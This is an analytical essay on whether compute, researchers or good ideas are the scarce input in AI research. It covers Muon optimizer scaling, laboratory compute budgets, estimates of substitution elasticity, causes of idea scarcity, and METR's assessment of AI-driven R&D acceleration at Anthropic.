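Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced Muon in 2024 through a public contest to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed error as quickly as possible. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes how Muon quickly broke the record. Contestants used one machine with eight H100s, and Muon cut the time from about 31 minutes to 25, so a single run cost less than $10. The idea had precedents in an earlier method called Shampoo and in 2022 work that equalised the directions first and averaged afterwards. Muon averages first, which works better. It is hard to predict that a change of order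 like this will help, but researchers can easily find out by trying it when each attempt takes half an hour.

Making Muon work in large models took more effort. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains one change the company had to make. Muon typically adjusts a weight by 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side. That is about 0.03 for a side of 1,024 and 0.008 for a side of 16,384, while AdamW's adjustments are usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Settings that suited a small model could therefore make a large one learn too slowly, so Moonshot multiplied Muon's adjustments by a factor that cancels the effect of matrix size.

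Training the 16-billion-parameter model took about 10^23 operations, since it used roughly 3 billion parameters for each token and trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. This was about 20,000 times as much compute as one run in the contest, though a cluster like DeepSeek's could do it in a day or two. How much compute Muon needed therefore depended on who had to be convinced. A few hours on one machine were enough to interest other researchers, but a company about to spend millions on a model wanted to see Muon work on a model much more like the one it planned to train.

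Running time was another worry. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation for a model like Llama 3 405B. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival method, calculated that if each GPU did Muon's multiplications for its own part of the model, the largest matrices alone would add about 24 seconds to each step, or nine months over roughly a million steps. The estimates differ so much because many GPUs would repeat the same calculation. Dividing the calculation among the GPUs avoids the repetition but adds communication, since Muon needs the whole matrix and large training runs split each matrix across several GPUs. *Dion3* (2026) offers a partial solution by compressing the momentum before equalising it.

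By 2026 engineers had largely dealt with this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a final training run for an 80-billion-parameter model in which each matrix was assigned to one GPU. That GPU collected the pieces of the matrix, did the calculation and sent the results back while data for the next group of matrices was already moving. This roughly halved the time of each Muon step. Muon is one success, but other methods may not work as well in large models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that a gain in small models may disappear at billions of parameters. Nobody has counted how many methods did best in small-scale comparisons and later failed.

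### Where a laboratory's research compute goes

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, not counting its final training runs, which is odd if published ideas take so little compute to test. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed, that money would buy 2.4 × 10^27 operations, enough to repeat every experiment in Barnett's 36 papers about 1,600 times. Even if the chips did only a third as much useful work, it would be enough to repeat them more than 500 times.

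The $5 billion spending figure is an estimate. Besides the $3 billion that OpenAI booked as training, press reports gave $1 billion for research, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research in 2024. The documents behind the reports dated from September, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of each released model's final run separately. The largest was GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and nearly $1.2 billion, with a middle value of around $390 million. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so most of the money went on something else.

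That money paid for artificial data, unreleased models and "derisking runs", which are rehearsals for a final run, often at a considerable fraction of its size. If a convincing test had to be as large as GPT-4.5, $4.5 billion would buy only about a dozen a year. So OpenAI could have had far more compute than it needed for experiments like those in published papers, but far too little for experiments at the frontier.

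A company that follows others should be able to skip many of these experiments and spend a larger share of its compute budget on final runs. Denain and Wu checked this with MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research and development compute over a year. MiniMax's share for final runs was more than twice OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be about the same as Z.ai's, though that estimate is probably a little low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Three companies are too few to establish whether followers generally spend a larger share on final runs.

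### Replacing compute with better choices

Researchers can ease a shortage of compute without buying more. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* and asked what very cheap research labour could achieve. The interviewees thought this labour could get a lot more out of the same compute by designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales, removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising ones early. They still expected the time that experiments take to limit progress.

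Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this kind of skill. They set eight machine-learning problems and gave each participant 40 hours on one H100. Participants only described the experiments they wanted and interpreted the results, while an AI system wrote and ran all the code, which removed differences in programming ability. Twenty-four human experts took part, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard. A participant who matched its score with half the compute was rated as having twice the "experimental taste".

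The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this scale, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. So on these problems, better choices replaced more than half of the compute the best humans used. The tasks had quick feedback and easily checked results, which makes good choices easier. Forty hours on an H100 is also only about as much compute as the original Transformer paper used, so the result doesn't show whether taste saves as much in an experiment on thousands of GPUs.

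In the CES formula, a researcher skilled enough to double the value of every experiment has the same effect as doubling K. Hiring more people of ordinary skill increases L instead, which has no effect without extra compute if σ is zero. So a laboratory might be able to replace compute with better researchers even if it couldn't do so with more researchers.

### Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution

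Until 2025, people arguing about σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, had to use estimates from outside AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate existed, and discusses a figure of about 0.7 for machines and workers in factories. If compute and researchers are weighted equally, a σ of 0.7 would mean that even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort only fivefold without more compute.

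Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of AI companies. A company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, a company with σ = 1 will have ten times as much compute per employee, and one with σ = 0.5 about three times as much.

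They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year), but the years they list add up to only 25. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts and other sources such as job advertisements, and compute prices came from GPU rental rates. They estimated σ at 2.58 from these data, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

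The formula assumes that an operation is equally useful in any year. But a test that was convincing for GPT-2 might not convince anyone building a model a thousand times larger. In their second model, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x is the benefit of learning from smaller experiments. If results from models a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

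Suppose a company's staff and wages stay the same while the price of an operation halves, its research compute quadruples, and its largest AI models grow fivefold. The first model uses the price of compute and the amount per employee, so σ = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The second uses the price and number of frontier-size experiments. Each experiment becomes 2.5 times as expensive and the company runs a fifth fewer of them, so σ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.4, or about 0.24. The same purchases therefore make researchers and compute look like substitutes in the first model and complements in the second.

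The results also vary with the details of the calculation.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, which is fair for the second column of estimates. In the first column, however, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to below 1. They also note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for training compute shouldn't change the estimate, but the estimate changes a lot. This is evidence against the first model, but it doesn't show that the second is right.

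The second estimate has a serious problem of its own, because they had no yearly data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. The number of frontier-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and a company like the one in the example can't appear there. Because they calculated research compute from training compute, the same quantity is on both sides of their equation, and they could estimate σ only from how headcount moved with relative prices. They admit in a footnote that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

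The assumed ratio of research to training spending, one-third, came from press reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research and $3 billion on training in 2024. Epoch AI used the same figures. If the $1 billion was half of a two-year cost, the ratio was two-thirds. If research means everything except final training runs, the ratio was about nine, which is 27 times the assumed value.

Such an error would do no harm if it were constant, because it would shift every observation for a company equally, but a changing ratio would be a problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though the total including experiments was probably higher. It also estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise to $9 billion in 2025. If so, research compute and final training compute moved in opposite directions just after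 the period the data cover, and they may well have done so earlier.

### What record pay offers say about scarcity

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. The New York Times reported that one of them, Matt Deitke, accepted about $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, enough to rent about 3,600 H100s around the clock at $2 per hour each. Meta evidently thought he could help more than those chips would.

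A company with a huge computer would pay a lot for a slightly better researcher whether or not people are scarcer than compute. If it spends $5 billion a year on research compute, someone who makes all of that compute 1.25% more productive is worth $62.5 million. The same person would be worth $62,500 to a company that spends $5 million. Record pay for researchers is therefore not strong evidence that people are scarcer than compute, since it may be a result of how much companies now spend on chips.

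High pay for researchers doesn't show what σ is either, because pay should rise with compute whether σ is high or low. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, a tenfold increase in compute makes an additional researcher 3.3 times as valuable if σ is 0.5, and 2.1 times as valuable if σ is 2. Staff's share of total spending would be more informative, since it falls as compute grows if σ is above 1 and rises if σ is below 1, but a few very large offers are weak evidence of that share.

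Companies also have other reasons to pay so much. A new employee brings knowledge of what worked and failed at a rival, and the rival loses that person. Meta had fallen behind, so it may have valued catching up quickly more than future ideas. Offers on this scale usually include a lot of shares and depend on how long the person stays. Few people have experience training the largest models because few companies have had the compute to do it, so a shortage of experts could result from an earlier shortage of compute.

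### Experiments on substitution

Better data on research spending would be the first step toward improving the estimates of σ. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report the share of their research and development spending that goes to compute, and argues that this would be easy because they already track the costs for budgets and taxes. Several years of these figures, with experiments listed separately from final training runs, would replace the weakest assumption in the estimates.

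Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment, which wouldn't depend on companies' own spending decisions, and Whitfill and Wu plan similar trials. Compute is easier to vary than staff, since a company can change a team's compute allowance overnight, but the change has to be large. Suppose that the output of similar teams commonly differs by a factor of nearly three in either direction, and that compute and labour start with equal weights. Reliably distinguishing σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 would then require about 4,500 teams in each group if half the teams had their compute doubled, or about 50 in each group if it were increased tenfold.

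Even 50 teams is a lot for one company, but it could give each team a lot of compute in some quarters and little in others, then compare the team's results between the two. It would have to stop teams with little compute from copying what the others found. It would also need a way to score discoveries that doesn't favour large experiments, such as retesting every proposed method at the same scale.

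A cheaper version of the experiment could use problems like those in TasteVal. Researchers could attempt them alone or in groups of four, with 10, 40 or 160 GPU-hours, which would show directly how far extra people make up for less compute. But Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run on one GPU isn't equivalent to a shorter run on several, because it leaves time for more rounds of learning from results, so the experiment would have to vary the number of GPUs and the time separately. It would also cover only small models.

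Finding out how much compute an idea needs at the frontier requires measuring how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. Henry Josephson wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2025 that a central point of disagreement is whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Large companies could start by checking their own records to see how often the methods that won small tests also won at the largest scale they tried. If nine in ten did, a small company could find most good ideas on modest hardware, but if only one in ten did, researchers without frontier-size experiments would have little chance of identifying the one that, like Muon, works at scale.

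## Why good new ideas might be scarce

If Sutskever is right that good ideas are now scarcer than compute, there are at least four possible reasons. Ideas may get harder to find as a field matures. Too few researchers may be looking outside the dominant approach. Companies may be keeping good ideas secret. Or there may be plenty of good ideas, but nobody can tell them from the bad ones before testing them. All four would leave a field with few breakthroughs for its size, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. But they call for different remedies, and more compute would help much more with some than with others.

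### Whether ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from outside machine learning. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. One of their examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the time they wrote, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

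This figure gives a rough value for φ, the exponent in the growth equation dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ that measures whether ideas get harder to find. If density (A) doubled every two years for 40 years, it rose about a millionfold. Its percentage growth stayed the same while research effort (F) rose 18-fold. If researchers lost nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1), A^(1−φ) must also have risen 18-fold. So 1 − φ is ln 18 / ln 1,000,000, or about 0.21, and φ is about 0.8. Each doubling of density raised the effort needed to sustain that growth rate by only about 16%.

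The equivalent figure for the whole US economy is much worse. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies a φ of about −2.1, so each doubling of productivity makes the same percentage improvement 8.6 times as hard. But productivity takes about fifty years to double, while chip density took two, so values of φ for such different measures aren't really comparable.

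Erdil and colleagues also made estimates for several kinds of software:

| Field | Measure of research effort | φ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests per day | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Authors of papers | 0.35 | −1.9 to 0.86 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 0.02 | −3.1 to 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | −0.02 | −2.9 to 0.79 |
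| Linear programming, used for scheduling and planning | Authors of papers | −0.29 | −4.0 to 0.75 |

The chess estimate is the most reliable. Stockfish's developers try out changes on a shared testing platform, which records how many tests it completes each day. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in playing strength into compute savings, counting 100 Elo rating points as roughly a factor of two. Their estimates of φ and λ imply that after efficiency doubles, keeping up the same percentage growth takes about 2.3 times as many tests a day. Progress wasn't smooth, and efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers started using a small neural network to judge positions.

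For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the rate of progress, so they combined it with a starting assumption about the exponents. That assumption ruled out any φ of 1 or more and had a median of 0. The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning ended up almost exactly at that median, so they are very weak evidence that ideas get harder to find. Counting only authors also leaves out the growth of compute for experiments. If that compute contributed to progress, ideas were harder to find than the table suggests.

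For language models, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year. On a steady path, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort equals λ/(1 − φ), which here is 1. If λ is 1, φ is 0, and if λ is 0.5, φ is 0.5. Either way, companies have to triple their effort every year to keep methods improving at the same rate.

One possible cause is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses team sizes and citation counts to argue that this burden is growing in AI. But teams may also have grown because large models need more engineers.

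When research effort and progress both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ). They can't distinguish ideas getting harder to find (a low φ) from researchers wasting effort by getting in each other's way (a low λ). In the extreme case of the US economy, Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data on researchers and productivity are about as informative about λ and φ separately as three independent years would be. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

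The same ambiguity affects machine learning. If thousands of people work on small variations of one design, many will duplicate each other's work, and progress per researcher will fall even if good ideas exist elsewhere.

### Whether too few people look elsewhere

Sutskever said that scaling led everyone to do the same thing. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for a similar pattern in 7.18 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most characteristic words from each paper's abstract, meaning words that appear often in it but rarely in other abstracts. They then measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread over these keywords.

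Their measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword appears in the same number of papers and close to 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all appearances. It stayed flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. That change is noticeable but not enormous. For comparison, four keywords that appear in 5, 7, 11 and 17 papers give a coefficient of 0.25, and four that appear in 4, 6, 10 and 20 give about 0.33.

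AI's share of computer science papers also grew, from 40% to over 55%. Researchers changed their main subfield about 919,000 times in the data, and 54% of those moves were into AI. Up to half of all moves could have ended in AI even if as many researchers had left it as joined it. Since at most 46% of the moves were out of AI, the data implies a net gain of at least 70,000 people, or about 2% of the 3.7 million researchers.

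This is mostly evidence that computer science has concentrated on AI, whereas Sutskever complained that people within AI were all pursuing one approach. Somebody who moves from databases to AI might well bring an unusual idea. The study's definition of AI is also very broad and covers fuzzy logic and even QR codes.

Lu and colleagues track individual ideas by treating each noun as one. A noun counts as in use in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next, and it "dies" after failing this test three years running. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. The number of nouns in use grew towards a ceiling and then fell below it, and this fall was slight after AlexNet but severe after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues infer that a bigger breakthrough attracts more attention and so leaves less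 variety from which researchers could build the next one. They see the start of another fall since 2022, but say there are too few years of data for a definite claim.

The ceilings come from fitting each period with an S-shaped curve plus a term for the later decline. Each fit has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet period, 2012 to 2017, has at most six yearly data points. Such a flexible curve could fit many different patterns, so I wouldn't read much into how far each period fell below its ceiling. The last few years are also hard to count because Lu and colleagues used a database copied in December 2025, which was probably still missing some of that year's papers.

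Nouns are also a rough substitute for ideas. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words. "Transformer" may not have counted as new in 2017, because papers about power grids already used the word. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns, which partly addresses this problem, although phrases are still only a substitute for ideas.

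Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that Transformers have reached a limit, because the data cover words, citations and careers, not how well models perform. Researchers could write about fewer topics and still improve their models quickly. Lu and colleagues accept that such convergence can be efficient, but worry about what it leaves for a successor to the Transformer. By their measure, AI research also produced new nouns at a higher rate than the rest of computer science.

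It is also unclear whether the Transformer caused the narrowing. Vaswani and colleagues published it in June 2017, too late to change what most computer scientists wrote about that year. Money and computing power were pouring into AI over the same period.

Institutions can narrow a field too. Several large conferences now ask people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 researchers, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the others. When reviewing duties rose steeply with submissions, the accepted papers clustered around those five people's interests. But the simulated reviewers' judgments depended far more on whether a paper suited their own interests than on its quality, so the result shows only that the policy could narrow a field.

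Benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare methods, could also hold back new ideas. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that benchmarking set the stage for deep learning's success. But a new approach will often score worse at first than one that thousands of people have already tuned. Hooker argued that it may also have to run on hardware better suited to the established method.

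### What universities can afford to try

Academics don't have products to release, so one might expect them to do much of the search for new approaches. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that universities use far less compute than companies. As this gap opened, purely academic teams became less common in topics that need a lot of compute, especially foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses).

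Access to compute is therefore correlated with who publishes on these topics, but that doesn't prove that compute is the cause. Companies also hired many academics in those years, which would have reduced the number of academic papers regardless of how much compute universities had.

By a rough calculation, a well-equipped university group with eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could train a model with 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens in about seven weeks. Experiments would be painfully slow, since comparing ten versions would take well over a year. By the same estimate, the group would need 37 years to complete the main training run of DeepSeek-V3.

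This could push academics toward the dominant approach or away from it. Some will study or adapt models that companies have already trained. Others will choose ideas that need little compute, which may be ones that companies aren't pursuing. Giving universities more compute would widen the range of ideas being tried only if they used it for something other than smaller versions of what companies already do.

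### What companies keep secret

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, training compute and main data sources. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld all of these and the training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

Some of the missing information would help outsiders judge new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. A university group can test a new reinforcement learning method on a small model, but has little published evidence for predicting how the method would perform on a large one.

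Some secrets don't last long. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it was trained. By January 2025 DeepSeek had released a comparable reasoning model and described its own training method. This fits what Yao Shunyu said about how quickly Chinese teams copy methods. But anyone who used o1 could see that the approach worked. An idea that only makes training cheaper is harder to detect from using the model, so it could stay secret much longer.

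Secrecy also wastes compute. Suppose five companies each test the same 100 ideas and find the same five that work. Together they run 500 tests to learn what they could have learned from 100. Publishing the five successes would spread them faster, but the other companies would also need to know about the 95 failures to avoid repeating them.

I doubt that secrecy is the main reason ideas seem scarce. If it were the whole explanation, people who have worked inside the companies and know some of the secrets should see plenty of ideas, but they disagree about whether there are plenty. Douglas, at Google, said that researchers had long lists of ideas they wanted to try. Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, said in 2025, as head of SSI, that there were more companies than ideas.

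If companies stop publishing their most original work, a study of published papers will find that research has narrowed even if it hasn't.

### Whether anyone can tell which ideas are good

Douglas's long lists suggest that the shortage may be in choosing which ideas to test. That takes research taste, which means judging, before the results are in, which changes are worth the compute. Thinking of changes to try is a different skill, and someone who can propose fifty experiments may not know which three to run. People often treat the two as one skill. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, mention a common split between "idea generation (taste)" and execution.

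A shortage of taste can look like a shortage of ideas. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, five of them good, and enough compute to test ten. Assume for simplicity that the tests are always right.

| Situation | Good ideas found, on average |
|---|---|
| The laboratory picks ten ideas at random | 0.5 |
| It has 200 ideas, ten of them good, and picks ten at random | 0.5 |
| It has compute for 20 tests and picks at random | 1 |
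| It tests ten, with enough taste that each has a 20% chance of being good | 2 |
| It has compute for 100 tests | 5 |

In the first situation, the laboratory finds nothing 58% of the time. Doubling the number of ideas wouldn't help unless the new ones were better on average, although its managers might conclude that they need more. With enough compute to test every idea, the laboratory would find all five good ones without any taste. So compute can replace taste in choosing what to test, but it is expensive.

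Some evidence suggests that experts find it hard to recognise good work. In 2021 NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of these papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on about 38%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. They also had an easier task than a research manager, because they could see the results.

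Lu and colleagues think reviewing has since become harder. Across 73,089 reviews, they found that reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5 between 2017 and 2025. Part of the fall could come from a change in venues, because ICLR is the only conference on their list before 2021 and most of the others appear only from 2023. They also conclude that neither citation data nor peer review reliably identifies the research that will lead to the next breakthrough. Identifying that research is much harder than choosing next week's experiments, and somebody could fail at it and still have good taste in everyday research.

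### Telling the explanations apart

The same increase in compute would have quite different effects depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Effect of more compute | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Helps, but each further improvement takes more | Over the years, fewer tests succeed, for unusual ideas as well as familiar ones |
| Too few people look elsewhere | Helps little if the same companies use it in the same way | Unusual ideas succeed at least as often as familiar ones for the same compute |
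| Companies keep ideas secret | Pays for rediscovering what others know | Private records at different companies contain many of the same unpublished methods |
| Nobody can tell which ideas are good | Helps a lot, because researchers can test more of them | Ideas that a company rejected succeed about as often as those it chose |

A company could test the last explanation by running a random sample of the ideas it turned down. If rejected ideas worked as often as chosen ones, the company's judgement would add nothing. If almost none of them worked, its judgement would be good, and it really would be short of good ideas. About 75 ideas in each group would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 20% from one of 5%. The rejected ideas would need equally careful engineering, or they could fail because of poor implementation.

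To test whether secrecy is part of the explanation, an outside auditor could compare companies' private lists of methods and publish only how much they overlap. A cheaper test would be to ask people who have worked at two of these companies how many of the second company's methods they already knew when they arrived.

Funders could test whether too few people work on alternatives to Transformers by giving large grants of compute to university groups with unusual ideas. If they chose the winners by lottery from all the technically sound proposals, they could compare the winners with similar groups that didn't get the extra compute. Some of the grants should go to groups working on Transformers, because otherwise a success might only show that academics were short of compute.

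## How AI systems that do research change which input is scarce

AI systems now write much of the code in machine-learning research and have begun to choose and run some of the experiments. This is close to the sudden increase in the supply of one input that would reveal a bottleneck.

If engineering was the bottleneck, research should speed up a lot as AI systems make coding faster. If compute was the bottleneck, researchers will soon have more experiments ready than their processors can run, and the pace of progress will hardly change until they get more. If good ideas were the bottleneck, laboratories will run many more experiments, but a smaller share of them will produce useful results.

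### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic publishes more about this than its rivals do. In May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged and succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic published these numbers days after filing to sell shares, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

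The last figure shows how much easier this kind of engineering has become, but a real training run has much less room for improvement. DeepSeek-V3's run reached about 20% of its chips' peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, so perfect code could have made it at most about five times as fast. Anthropic warns that its best-known figure, the eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

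In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what. If the figure is right and people no longer had to spend any time on that work, they could do about a third more of everything (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). To double the pace of research, Claude would also have to make people much faster at the work they still lead, or do far more of the work it leads than people would have done.

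Staff surveys give the largest productivity estimates and are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what that might mean. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, without AI or fatigue, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

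In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and thought it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Later that year Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best outside evidence so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

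The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's methods had become. They did not try the unreleased models.

To measure progress they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, or about two years of the old progress in one year. Other calculations gave different answers:

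| Calculation | Rate compared with the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's estimate when it released Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

The interval in the first row is too narrow because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Most of the other assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

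Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is easier to explain, because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress kept its usual pace except for one big jump with Mythos Preview.

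All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Research includes many tasks that have neither.

### What sped Anthropic up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had earlier suggested that the Mythos Preview jump might have occurred because the model was larger than the trend, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. The unreleased models that came after Mythos Preview make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

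Training compute still grew and still helped, but its growth did not speed up. The finding alone does not rule out a role for compute used in experiments, since a company can give its researchers many more processors without enlarging the final training run.

METR estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and that the company's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. One would expect this if engineering had been the bottleneck.

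If overall progress doubles in speed, methods may be improving considerably more than twice as fast as before. Suppose half the old progress came from growing training compute and half from better methods and data. If total progress rose from 1 to 1.9 while compute's contribution stayed at 0.5, the contribution of methods and data rose from 0.5 to 1.4, or 2.8-fold. If AI caused 80% of the increase, that contribution would have risen only to 0.68 without AI. On these assumptions, AI roughly doubled the contribution of methods and data.

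One would like to use that doubling to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. The missing number is how much AI multiplied the labour. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about fourfold in March. By October, users of the best internal model put it at about twelvefold, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence, since it comes from informal polls in the company's chat system. With equal weights on compute and labour, and compute held fixed, the CES formula gives these gains in research effort:

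| Gain in staff productivity | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.0× | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2.3× |
| 12× | 1.0× | 1.8× | 3.5× | 5.0× |

A twofold gain fits a fourfold rise in staff productivity if σ is 1, and fits a twelvefold rise nearly as well if σ is 0.5. The two cases look alike today, but if σ is 1, more AI labour keeps helping without limit, whereas if σ is 0.5, even an infinite amount would add only another 8% until the laboratory got more compute for experiments.

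The finding is evidence against σ = 0, roughly the value Whitfill and Wu estimated with frontier-size experiments, because extra labour would have had no effect if σ were 0. That inference fails if Anthropic's researchers also got much more compute for their experiments over the same year.

### Redactions and replies

METR saw no limit in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. The finding also doesn't rule out a bottleneck, since a laboratory can keep improving its models for a year while one input holds it back more than the others.

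Readers can't examine the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The newsletter thezvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages and that the cuts include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part of the assessment most directly relevant to which input is scarce.

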